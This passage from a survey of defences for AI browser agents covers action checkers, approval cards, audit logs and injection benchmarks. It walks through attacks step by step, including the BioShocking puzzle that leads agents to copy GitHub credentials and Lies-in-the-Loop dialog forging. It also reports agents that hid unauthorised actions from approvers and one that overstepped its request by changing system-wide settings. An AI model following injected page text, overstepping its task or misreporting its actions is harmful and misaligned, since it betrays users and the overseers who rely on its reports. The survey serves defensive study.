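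References to authority had a similar effect. When the researchers removed words such as "government" and "bank" from the pages that used a trusted identity, attack success fell by 14.3% on average. In one task, Agent-E had explained that it acted to comply with government regulations. Without the word "government", it logged that it should not disclose personal information.

### How SUPERVISOR checks an action

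Wu and colleagues built a defence called SUPERVISOR, which runs between the agent's model and the browser. It works as follows:

1. Before the task begins, SUPERVISOR extracts facts from the background, such as the HR department's address.
2. A language model reads the user's request and sets two limits. The permission level is 0 for navigation, 1 for risky clicks such as downloads and authorisations, or 2 for writing and submitting content. The sensitivity level is S0 for ordinary text such as a search term, S1 for personal information such as a phone number, or S2 for identifiers such as a card number.
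3. When the agent proposes an action, a model compares the text around the target element with the extracted facts and answers "safe" or "unsafe".
4. If the action is a click, another model call works out from the HTML what the click would do. If the agent is about to type, a further call classifies the text's sensitivity. SUPERVISOR compares the results with the limits from step 2.
5. A decision engine either passes the action to the browser or blocks it and gives the reason.

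For the survey, step 2 would probably allow nothing more sensitive than personal information. A card number is S2, so SUPERVISOR would block it even without any information about the prize draw. The CV case is harder because an email address is within the sensitivity limit, so only the comparison in step 3 can detect the extra letter.

The sensitivity limit applies to the whole task, which weakens it for purchases. If the user asks the agent to buy something, the limit has to allow a card number, and the agent can then enter that number in any field on any site.

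The permission levels may have a similar problem. The published prompt returns a single level, so if each level includes the ones below it, a form-filling task at level 2 would also permit downloads and camera access. Wu and colleagues mention a separate list of permitted operations for each task, which would avoid this, but the prompt does not produce one.

### How far the results reach

SUPERVISOR reduced attack success by an average of 78.1% relative to no defence, leaving roughly 15% of attacks successful. AGrail, another defence that checks each action, reduced it by 63.9%. On 500 ordinary tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark, the completion rate fell from 81.7% to 79.0% with SUPERVISOR and to 72.4% with AGrail. SUPERVISOR added 7.7% to the running time.

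The test favoured the defence, however, because the same two variables define the attacks and the checks, so every attack contained a violation of the kind SUPERVISOR checks for. In three of the five patterns, the researchers had also written the contradicting fact into the prompt. One sample task asks the agent to buy a computer and states that the official website does not offer such a discount. A user who knew that and thought to mention it would be hard to fool even without the defence.

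Wu and colleagues also describe a job application that SUPERVISOR stopped and the other defences missed. A pop-up prompted for an ID number, but the background included a statement that the official process required no sensitive information. Without that statement, the environment check would have had no information that contradicted the pop-up. A saved user profile or a directory of official addresses could supply some of these facts, but the experiments don't show how often these sources would contain the fact needed.

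Unverifiable claims also pass. SUPERVISOR instructs the model to object only to contradictions, so a shop the user has never heard of can invent its history, reviews and returns policy. Link-safety services could fill part of this gap, but the researchers left them switched off because their test pages ran locally.

In 50 cases where an attack got through, they found three kinds of failure:

- **Missed contradictions.** The background said that authorised sellers never discount Apple products, and the page offered an extra 30% off. SUPERVISOR accepted it. Such misses happened on pages with a lot of text.
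- **Limits that were too loose.** A request to "complete the form" led SUPERVISOR to permit personal data, so a malicious field asking for private information passed.
- **Misjudged sensitivity.** SUPERVISOR treated "my office address" as ordinary text.

None of the attackers adapted to the defence, and Wu and colleagues list adaptive attackers as an open question. SUPERVISOR's models read the page's text and HTML, so an attacker could try to mislead them through either. For instance, an attribute that made a download button look like a plain link might mislead the model that classifies clicks.

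The ordinary WebVoyager tasks mostly involve finding information, such as a recipe, so they provide little evidence of how often SUPERVISOR would block a card number that the user wanted to send.

The paper's claim that SUPERVISOR works equally well with any model is weaker than it looks. The team ran 100 attack tasks inside SUPERVISOR with seven models, from a small open model to GPT-5. Average attack success ranged only from 16.6% to 18.2%. The team based its claim on a *p*-value of 0.99 from a chi-square test, which checks whether differences are larger than chance would produce.

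A high *p*-value means that chance could easily explain the differences, but it does not prove that there are none. With about 500 runs per model, the test could easily miss a true gap of three or four points between two models. It also does not account for the fact that all seven models faced the same tasks. The choice of framework made a much larger difference, with average success ranging from 9.3% on SeeAct to 26.0% on Browser Use.

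### Chrome's critic does not read the page

Google made a different choice with the User Alignment Critic, the separate model that compares the agent's actions with the user's goal in Chrome. Parker says the critic receives metadata about a proposed action but no unfiltered web content, so persuasive text on a page cannot reach it directly. The critic approves or vetoes the action. After a veto, the main model receives feedback and can try another plan, or hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

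In the survey example, the critic could flag typing a card number on a survey site, and the promised prize would not affect its decision because it has no access to the page's claims. This also limits what it can catch. In the misaddressed CV example, it could detect the extra letter only if the metadata included the recipient and the user's goal included the correct address. The critic therefore checks intention consistency and leaves environment consistency to other safeguards.

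Google has not published a list of what the metadata contains. If it includes a button's accessible name, a subscription button that its author named "No thanks" would look as harmless to the critic as to the agent. Google Cloud's page promises that the critic vetoes hijacked actions "instantly", but neither that page nor Parker's gives a detection rate or the rate at which the critic blocks actions the user wanted.

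### What a request authorises

Both defences assume that someone can tell what the user's request covers. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents disagree about this. The study built working local copies of 363 reported scam websites and tested six recent models on them. Each site showed a sign of the fraud before the final step. The models completed the harmful action on 11% to 35% of the sites. They paid in 28% of the scams that involved a payment, but handed over credentials, card details or wallet access in only 2% of the scams that sought these.

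In 220 of the 492 runs where a scam succeeded, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent paid a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus and accurately described the fee while paying it.

In 317 of the 354 runs where agents expressed concern but continued, they cited the user's request as the reason. Agents that stopped also often cited the request, saying it did not cover the site's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions. Wu, Liu and colleagues caution that the agents' stated reasons may not be what caused their behaviour.

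*MobileGrail* (2026), a study of safety checks for phone agents, distinguishes filling in a missing detail from expanding the task. If the user wants a hotel's address in a calendar entry, the agent can take it from the booking confirmation. But if the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to someone, forwarding it would be a new disclosure, which the user has to authorise.

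By this rule, the 200-rouble fee would need the user's approval because it adds a payment. The false account number in the plumber's invoice would not need approval, since it fills in a detail the user left open. The rule limits what a page can add to a task, but it provides no way to check whether the detail is correct.

Checking only whether an action helps with the task is too permissive. Paying the fee, for example, looked like a step towards withdrawing the bonus, so it could pass this test. Task Shield, an earlier defence, uses the test, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an action can be relevant to a task without being authorised.

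The page's settings can also change what an otherwise correct action does. Suppose the user asks for a train ticket and the site has already ticked a box for travel insurance. Clicking "Pay" matches the request but also buys the insurance. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) presents Veer, a defence that looks for such settings and changes them before the agent acts. Veer has to infer from the page which settings affect the outcome.

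### Limits set before any page loads

A harness can also derive limits from the request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker wrote. Several systems do this, at very different levels of detail. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) classifies the user's goal as read-only or read-write. If the user only wants a summary, it blocks requests that would change data, even on permitted sites. In Prismata, a model given only the task decides which kinds of author the agent needs content from. Cancelling a subscription, for example, requires no user posts or advertisements. CELLMATE, as described earlier, selects from policies that each site has written.

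*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) gives the most exact limits. In its main scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise a page about exporting billing data. A note on the page presents an access review as a required first step. The agent follows the link and approves a third party's access to the user's account. In a second scenario, a note leads the agent to register a webhook, an address to which a service will keep sending the account's data. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in all 73 runs.

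Hossen's defence gives the service a list of exactly what the user's task authorises, such as which third party may access which account or which webhook address the agent may register. The service rejects anything not on the list.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 73 of 73 completed |
| Attack, policy stated in the agent's instructions (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 7 of 10 completed |
| Attack, policy enforced by the service | 0 of 70 completed |
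| Action that the user had named, policy enforced by the service | 73 of 73 completed |

The agent still sent the forbidden request in all 70 runs with the defence, so the protection came from the service's comparison, not from better judgement by the model. Hossen also tested a near miss, in which the user authorised access to one account and the page requested access to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the page's request in all five runs, and the service rejected the approval each time. A list that named only the third party would have accepted these approvals.

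These results show that enforcement works when the list is correct. Hossen's program recognises only two forms of request and returns an empty list for any other, so the results don't show that software can write the list from an ordinary request. The service must also have a way to identify when an agent is operating the account, and must receive the list through a channel that web pages cannot alter.

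Turning a free-form request into a policy that limits the agent's actions usually takes a language model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that existing systems rarely validate the model's output. A correct policy would allow exactly the actions that the user's request allows, but nobody can check this directly because the request itself is ambiguous. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that if the same model also acts for the user, an attacker who manipulates it could get it to write itself wider permissions. CELLMATE and Prismata show the policy-writing model only the user's request, which keeps page text out of that step but does not remove the ambiguity.

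### When the request is vague

SUPERVISOR and Hossen's defence handle vague requests in opposite ways. SUPERVISOR inferred from "complete the form" that the agent could enter personal data. In Hossen's webhook test, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks shown in a guide. The request contained no address, so the list of allowed addresses was empty and the service rejected every registration. It would have rejected a legitimate address too, and the user would have had to repeat the request with the address included. Hossen did not measure how often that would happen in daily use.

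Some requests let someone else decide what the agent does. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* gives the example of a user asking an agent to find an email from their boss and follow whatever instructions it contains. A system that fixes its operations in advance cannot support this request, because the operations come from the email. *MobileGrail* allows such requests but limits them. If the user tells the agent to do what Ella says, and Ella asks for a transfer to her own account, the agent still needs specific approval for the transfer.

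Vague requests can lead to harm even without an attacker, because people rarely list what an agent must not do. In an example from *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a user wanted a restricted account for one person, but the agent changed the remote-login settings for the whole system.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that agents for software operations tend to act on unclear requests rather than ask what the user meant. Most of their errors in choosing what to change came from requests that did not name the target. Loose wording about the purpose mattered less when there was only one possible target. How often an agent asked also depended on its harness, with the same model asking in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness and 10.5% in another.

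Those were coding agents, so the rates may not carry over to browsers, but the advice to name the target probably does. A request that names the shop, the payee or the address gives both consistency checks something definite to compare. A short general warning may also help. When Wu, Liu and colleagues added one sentence telling the agent that some websites might be scams, successful scams fell by 24 percentage points across three models, while completion on legitimate sites fell by 3 points.

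### BioShocking and false situations

A page can also mislead an agent about what kind of situation it is in. The security company LayerX demonstrated this with an attack named BioShocking, which Mascellino reported in June 2026 in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*.

The user asks the agent to solve a puzzle on a web page. The puzzle rewards wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent learns that the usual rules do not apply. The next instruction on the page is to open another address and copy the contents of a text box. That address redirects to the user's code repository on GitHub, where the text box contains login credentials. The agent copies them and submits them to the attacker as the next move in the game.

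LayerX tested six products, including Atlas, Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and all six disclosed the credentials. LayerX does not say how many times it ran the test. It also reports no comparison with the same instruction and redirect on an ordinary page, so we can't tell how much the game contributed to the result.

This attack is hard for an environment check to catch. The page's arithmetic is plainly wrong, but a game can have strange rules, so a checker could reasonably accept it. The claim that matters is that the credentials belong to the game, which the page never states.

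An intention check is more likely to stop this attack, though LayerX tested neither SUPERVISOR nor Chrome's critic. A puzzle should not require a login credential, so SUPERVISOR would probably set a low sensitivity limit. The model call that classifies typed text receives only that text, not the story about the game. Chrome's critic would not read the puzzle either, and Parker says it also vets pages that redirect to a new origin.

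According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's patch failed and Perplexity closed the report without acting. The other three companies did not reply. LayerX recommends that agents flag language suggesting that the normal rules no longer apply, and ask the user before reading data from a logged-in account. Asking the user could stop the theft even if the model still treated the page as a game, provided that the user understood the question and said no.

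## Evidence for the person who approves or reviews an action

A confirmation request helps only if it describes what the agent is about to do, and many do not. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in production agents show a raw command on one line. Some, including Manus's default prompt, show only "Allow this action?" In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found no way to set a permission policy for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode.

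### When the agent writes the request

A harness can ask the model to describe the pending action in a sentence. The description is easy to read, but the model may have based it on hostile page text. *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, from the security company Checkmarx, shows that text a coding assistant reads can alter its approval dialog, so that the user approves a harmful action that looks harmless. Checkmarx calls this attack "Lies-in-the-Loop".

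Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, measured how much the source of an action's description matters. In one example, the user asks an agent to email a report to their boss, and the compromised agent adds a blind copy to an attacker. The agent's description mentions only the boss. An approval card that ordinary code builds from the actual call lists both addresses and marks the agent's explanation as untrusted.

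The team gave both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the action when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card. The models caught 30% of all the attacks in this test with the agent's description and 98% with the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. No people took part, so the test shows that the card contained the necessary information, but not that a busy user would notice it.

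### The Verifiable Action Card

Irshad and colleagues built a similar card for web pages. In one of their tests, a page has a button labelled "Save draft", but the button's form transfers money to an attacker. The Verifiable Action Card handles such a click as follows:

1. Before the click, ordinary code finds the button and its form in the DOM. It reads the form's destination, the recipient, the amount and any file the form will upload. The model supplies none of these.
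2. The code checks the page's structure for signs that the action will commit the user to something, such as a form that submits data. It does not rely on the button's label for this.
3. It compares the recipient and the amount with the user's typed request. If either is missing from the request, or if the user only asked for information, the card carries a warning.
4. The card appears in the browser's own interface, which the page cannot restyle or cover with extra text. "Deny" is the default.
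5. After the user approves, the browser compares the recipient and the amount in the outgoing request with the approved values. If they differ, it cancels the action and shows the card again.

Step 5 protects against pages that change after approval. One test page showed the correct payee until the user approved, then replaced it, and the comparison stopped the payment. Irshad and colleagues leave systematic tests with changing pages to future work.

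The full benchmark has 13 attacks and 11 ordinary tasks. The results below come from 293 trials with five models, three of which account for only 45 trials in total.

| Confirmation | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| A summary based on the page's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |

In these trials, a program stood in for the person and denied every card with a warning. The 0% result therefore shows that the card's checks caught the attacks, but not that people would heed the warnings. The card blocked no ordinary tasks, but the researchers had designed those tasks so that any outside recipient or amount appeared in the user's request.

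Real requests are often less complete. "Pay the plumber's invoice", for example, contains no amount, so the published rules would produce a warning for both a genuine invoice and a false one, and the simulated user would deny both. A real user would see the account number on the card but would still have to find out whose account it was.

The card can also omit a recipient. The published procedure stores one recipient per form and overwrites it when another field matches, so the card might show only one address for a message sent to two. If a script assembles the request after the click, the form could contain no recipient to read.

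### What people approve when the facts are accurate

Some harmful actions look correct even when the card describes them accurately. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct, but the agent had already put the wrong data in the file.

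Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide on 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the volunteer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
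| The same facts, plus a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more information, but they still approved about one in four with the best interface. The adjusted improvement from the log to the combined statement was 7.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, since the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The statements in this study were always correct. In a separate test, the software that would have to produce them detected 89.2% of violations, and a violation it missed would never reach the approver.

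*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time, although the prompts stated the data, recipient or amount involved. Approval was lowest (20.6%) for posting publicly that the user was travelling and highest (88.2%) for phoning the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help, so not every approval was necessarily a mistake.

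Writing rules in advance did not improve protection. Another 35 participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were then asked about under those rules.

Watching the agent work can't reliably replace a good approval prompt. In Li, Dai and colleagues' *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people did realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people supervising an agent focused on the path it had chosen and noticed less of the surrounding page. Some missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser.

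### Approval fatigue

People also pay less attention as requests accumulate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test, which used a coding agent. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. They rejected the command 13.6% of the time overall. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

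Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more common among those who saw it late, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. The figures also come from a test environment, where testers had less to lose than a user paying a bill.

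The detection rate was far lower than in Hossain and colleagues' study, where volunteers rejected at least 45% of harmful requests even with the shortest description. One likely reason is that half of the requests in that study were harmful, so volunteers had reason to look closely. In daily use, nearly every request is legitimate. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may need changes more often.

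An attacker can exploit an approver's fatigue by making the agent send repeated approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with a simulated human approver, and the attack succeeded 45% to 60% of the time even against their own design, which limits the number of requests. Harnesses therefore need to save prompts for actions with serious consequences. INTACT would have asked for consent on about one in ten ordinary tasks, while the Verifiable Action Card averaged nearly one confirmation per ordinary task in a benchmark where every such task involved submitting something.

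### A useful record of one payment

Suppose the user approves the invoice payment, and a week later the plumber says the money never arrived. To find out what happened, the user needs a record that the harness wrote, because the agent's account may be false. *The Agent Knew* (2026) describes agents that took an unauthorised action and then asked for permission as if they had not yet taken it. When the approver refused, the agents reported that they had been unable to complete the action. Only the environment log showed that the action had already succeeded.

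Irshad and colleagues' sample log entry lists the action's details, the reasons for the warning, the user's decision and whether the action ran. It has no time, screenshot or copy of the page. A fuller record of the payment would contain these items:

| Item | What it helps to prove | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the observation, approval and click | The order of events and the age of the agent's view | That the computer's clock was correct |
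| Page address | Which site the browser had open | That the site was honest |
| Frame origins | Which embedded documents came from other parties | Who wrote text that a script added to the main page |
| DOM snapshot | The form's fields, values and stated destination at that moment | What a person could see, or what a script did later |
| Screenshot | What was visible in the captured area | Where a button led or what hidden fields contained |
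| Target element | Which control the harness selected | What the site did with the click |
| Provenance | Which party's code added or changed the control | Who supplied the words that the code displayed |
| User's request and approval | What the user typed and which action they approved | What the user meant or noticed |
| Result confirmed by the site | That the bank reported a payment and gave it a reference | That the money reached the plumber |

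The log should keep the DOM snapshot and screenshot that the model used to make its decision, because a fresh capture could show a page that had already changed. For a payment, a second capture just before the click would show whether the price or payee had changed while the model was working. To record the result, the harness can open the bank's list of transactions and save the entry, since a model's message that the payment succeeded is weak evidence.

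For the false invoice, this record would show that the account number came from the email, that the user approved it and that the bank accepted it. The user would then know where the error entered, even though all the software worked as intended.

### Unaltered, authentic and true

A good record can still leave doubt about whether someone changed it later, whether the bank's server sent the page, and whether the page was accurate, and each of these questions requires different evidence.

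A hash can reveal later changes. It is a short value that software computes from a file, and in practice any edit to the file produces a different value. A log can link its entries by including the previous hash in the next calculation:

*h<sub>n</sub>* = *H*(*h<sub>n−1</sub>* ‖ *r<sub>n</sub>*)

Here *r<sub>n</sub>* is the new entry, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two values. Editing an old entry changes its hash and every hash after it. But someone who controls the whole log can edit an entry and recalculate the hashes. To prevent this, the harness can sign the latest hash with a private key that the agent cannot reach, or send the hash to someone else for safekeeping.

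Kodathala and colleagues' design combines a linked log with a signature from the user's phone for each approved action. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The team read the code and documentation of ten frameworks for building agents and found none that produces a record an outsider could verify in this way.

The signature proves that the user's phone approved a particular action, but not that the user saw that action, because the phone's security hardware does not display the value being signed. If the approval page showed one payment and requested a signature for another, the signature would still be valid. Hashing and signing also cannot correct an entry that was false when the harness wrote it.

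Proving what the bank's server sent is harder. HTTPS lets the browser check that it has reached the right server, but the browser and server then protect their messages with keys they both hold. The user's computer could use those keys to fabricate a reply that looks as if the server sent it, so an outsider can't rely on a saved copy of the connection.

TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, addresses this by involving an independent verifier in the connection. The user's computer and the verifier each hold part of the key material, so the computer cannot fake the server's reply on its own. The verifier can then attest that the reply came from a particular site, and the user can keep parts of the reply private. Outsiders still have to trust that the user and the verifier did not collude. The calculations that the computer and the verifier perform together also add traffic and delay.

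Such a proof covers the server's reply, not the finished page. Scripts may have changed the page after it arrived, and embedded frames come from other servers. If the site showed the agent a special version, the proof would confirm that the site sent it but would not show what other visitors saw.

For a payment, the bank could provide simpler evidence by signing its confirmation. Many organisations already sign their outgoing email with a key linked to their domain, using a standard called DKIM. A confirmation email in its original form can be better evidence of what the bank sent than a screenshot of its website, as long as the key for checking the signature is still available.

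None of this evidence shows that the content is true. Even a perfect proof would confirm only that the webmail server sent the message with the false account number. The user could find the error by calling the plumber on a phone number they already had.

### How accurately reviewers judge a run

Few users would read a full record after every task, so developers often have a model review agents' runs. *DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to grade web agents on 181 tasks in which the user changes the request partway through. The grading separates claims that a reviewer can check in the agent's final answer (for the invoice, "the agent said it paid €240") from claims that need evidence from the pages the agent visited ("the bank's page showed a payment of €240").

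DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the five agents in the test and was also one of them. It had the highest task success rate, at 43.1%, followed by Gemini-3.8-Flash at 42.5%. A slight bias toward its own work could produce a gap this small, so the comparison needs checking against human judgments.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, volunteers made the right decision 68.3% of the time with the short description and 80.8% with the best interface. They judged single requests from a few lines of text and a log, so these rates may not carry over to a full run with dozens of screenshots. The 98% catch rate of Kodathala and colleagues' model approvers has the same limitation.

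A model that reviews a run by reading the pages the agent saw could fall for the same injection. As with Chrome's critic, the harness could withhold the page text and give the reviewer only facts from the record, such as the payee and the amount. The reviewer might then miss a misleading label that explains why the agent clicked.

### The privacy cost of keeping logged-in pages

Page snapshots that help explain a payment also contain unrelated information. A snapshot of the webmail page may include the subject lines of other messages, and a snapshot of the bank's page may include the account balance and recent purchases. A DOM snapshot can also capture hidden tokens or a password that appears on the screen only as dots. Someone who steals the log, possibly months after the task, gets all of this information.

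Participants in *PrivWeb* (2025), a study of privacy protection for web agents, wanted control over what agents collect. One wanted an alert and an extra confirmation whenever the user entered a sensitive context. Another said they would never read the documentation on how an agent uses their information. Together with the evidence on fatigue, this suggests that a harness should store little by default instead of asking about every page.

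For the invoice, the harness could keep the payment form and the relevant message and discard the rest of both pages. It could remove passwords and tokens before saving anything, and delete the screenshots once the payment can no longer be disputed.

The harness can delete items without breaking the log if it hashes each item separately and links only the hashes. The hash of a deleted screenshot can then stay in place. Short values need more care, because someone could recover a four-digit code from its hash by trying all 10,000 possibilities. Adding a long random value to the code before hashing prevents this, provided the harness deletes the random value along with the code.

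## How well current agents resist, and how this is tested

Approval prompts and logs matter most when an agent follows instructions on a hostile page. System cards, the safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models, include figures on how often this happens. In September 2026, both companies reported that their newest models resisted prompt injections better than their direct predecessors.

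### The developers' latest figures

The table combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan, a security company, collects its attacks through public competitions in which people write injections against leading models.

| Model | Who ran the test | Safeguards | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
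| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Not stated | Success per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | On | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan | General classifiers only | At least one success in 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gray Swan | Those in the public version, if any | At least one success in 15 attempts | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, in a browser | Off | Success per attempt, 10 attempts per environment | 2.64% |
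| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, in a browser | On | Success per attempt, 10 attempts per environment | 0% |

Gray Swan's attacks are designed to make the agent steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make a payment. The tasks involve coding, calling tools and operating a computer through its screen. Fable 5.1 was weakest at the screen tasks, where the 15-attempt rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for calling tools. The screen tasks are the most similar to what a browser agent does when it works from screenshots.

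The results also depend on which attacks are used. Anthropic earlier reported a 15-attempt rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on 1,130 of Gray Swan's attacks. The same model's rate was 4.8% on a later set of 1,804. In the later test, an older Claude model could also answer some requests, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

The security company PromptArmor claims that its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, part of Google's newer Gemini 4 family. The benchmark covers office workflows such as analysing a bond portfolio, so it provides little evidence about web browsing.

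### What the zero in the browser test means

Anthropic's browser test has 110 environments, each with an attack that the agent sees in a screenshot or in the page's text. A program checks whether the attack worked. Without safeguards, 29 of 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. None did with auto mode, which scans incoming content for injections and blocks dangerous actions.

Safeguards can affect an attack's success rate more than the choice of model does. In an earlier version of the test, with 129 environments, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.08% of the time with auto mode. No attacks on Opus 5 with auto mode succeeded in that version, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated this as a possible solution to the problem.

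The current test is limited evidence of resistance. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on the newer ones, so the results show how well the newer models resist attacks tuned to a predecessor. The sample is also small. Even if the 110 environments were a random sample of hostile pages, zero successful attacks would be compatible with up to about 2.7% of such pages being able to fool the agent.

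Auto mode is also optional. Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always scans incoming content, but Anthropic reports no browser result for scanning alone.

Another safeguard weakened resistance to attacks. When a classifier detects sensitive cybersecurity or biology content, an older Claude model answers in place of Fable 5.1. Among attempts without injection safeguards, about 16% triggered this switch, and they accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when an older model took over and 0.9% of the time when Fable 5.1 answered throughout. The attacks that triggered the switch may also have been stronger than the rest.

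Researchers have still succeeded in attacking products that people use. SC Media reports that in Zenity's August 2026 demonstrations, injections made Anthropic's Claude extension send phishing emails and made Gemini in Chrome delete servers on Amazon's cloud service. Google fixed every flaw that Zenity reported to it, while the other companies left some unfixed. The demonstrations came with no success rates and may have used older models than those in the table.

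### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a language model that the company trained to attack its Atlas browser. The attacker proposes an injection and tries it in a simulator, which returns a record of the Atlas agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then uses this record to revise the injection. Training rewards successful attacks, so the attacker improves over time.

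eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes one result. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent on attacks like this, giving priority to those that still worked, as ITPro reports.

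OpenAI has said that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI also used an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-6 Astra, and its internal test of Astra uses GPT-Red's attacks. The 0.21% may therefore partly reflect Astra's training against the same attacker. For its tests of jailbreaks (user requests meant to get around a model's refusals), OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that was not used in training. It does not describe doing the same for injections.

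### How a low rate becomes a high one

An attacker who fails once can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports measured rates from a 2025 Gray Swan test that can be used to check the formula.

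| Attempts | Formula, with *p* = 4.7% | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula is close at ten attempts but much too high at 100, because the attempts are not independent: attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and almost always fail in others. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 using a computer through its screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, where the formula predicts near certainty. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

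The same clustering appears in Anthropic's browser test. Fable 5.1's 29 failures occurred in only ten of the 110 environments, whereas about 26 would have had at least one failure if the failures had been spread at random. A reader therefore needs both the rate per attempt and the rate per scenario, because they measure different things.

An attacker can also get many attempts by reaching many people, as in Anthropic's example of one hostile email sent to a thousand inboxes. Single Gray Swan attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 at a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a thousand emails would lead to about one successful attack on average.

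### What the attacker controls

Academic benchmarks publish their rules, so it is easier to see what their scores cover. *WASP* (2025) uses working copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker is an ordinary user who can post an issue or a comment but can't change the site. *SecureWebArena* (2025) has six simulated websites and six kinds of attack. Some attacks change the user's prompt, and others change the page.

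*From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) introduces WebMASLab, a set of simulated web services for testing single agents and teams of agents. The agents can use a Chrome profile with saved passwords. The attacker controls only web content and has no access to the user's computer or browser profile.

| Test | What the attacker controls | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| WASP | Posts on an honest site | Two scores: the agent starts to follow the injection, or it completes the attacker's goal |
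| SecureWebArena | The prompt or parts of the page | Separate scores for the agent's reasoning, its actions and the final outcome |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Text inside content the agent reads | The agent carries out the harmful action |
| Anthropic's browser test | Content the agent is certain to see | A program confirms that the injection worked |

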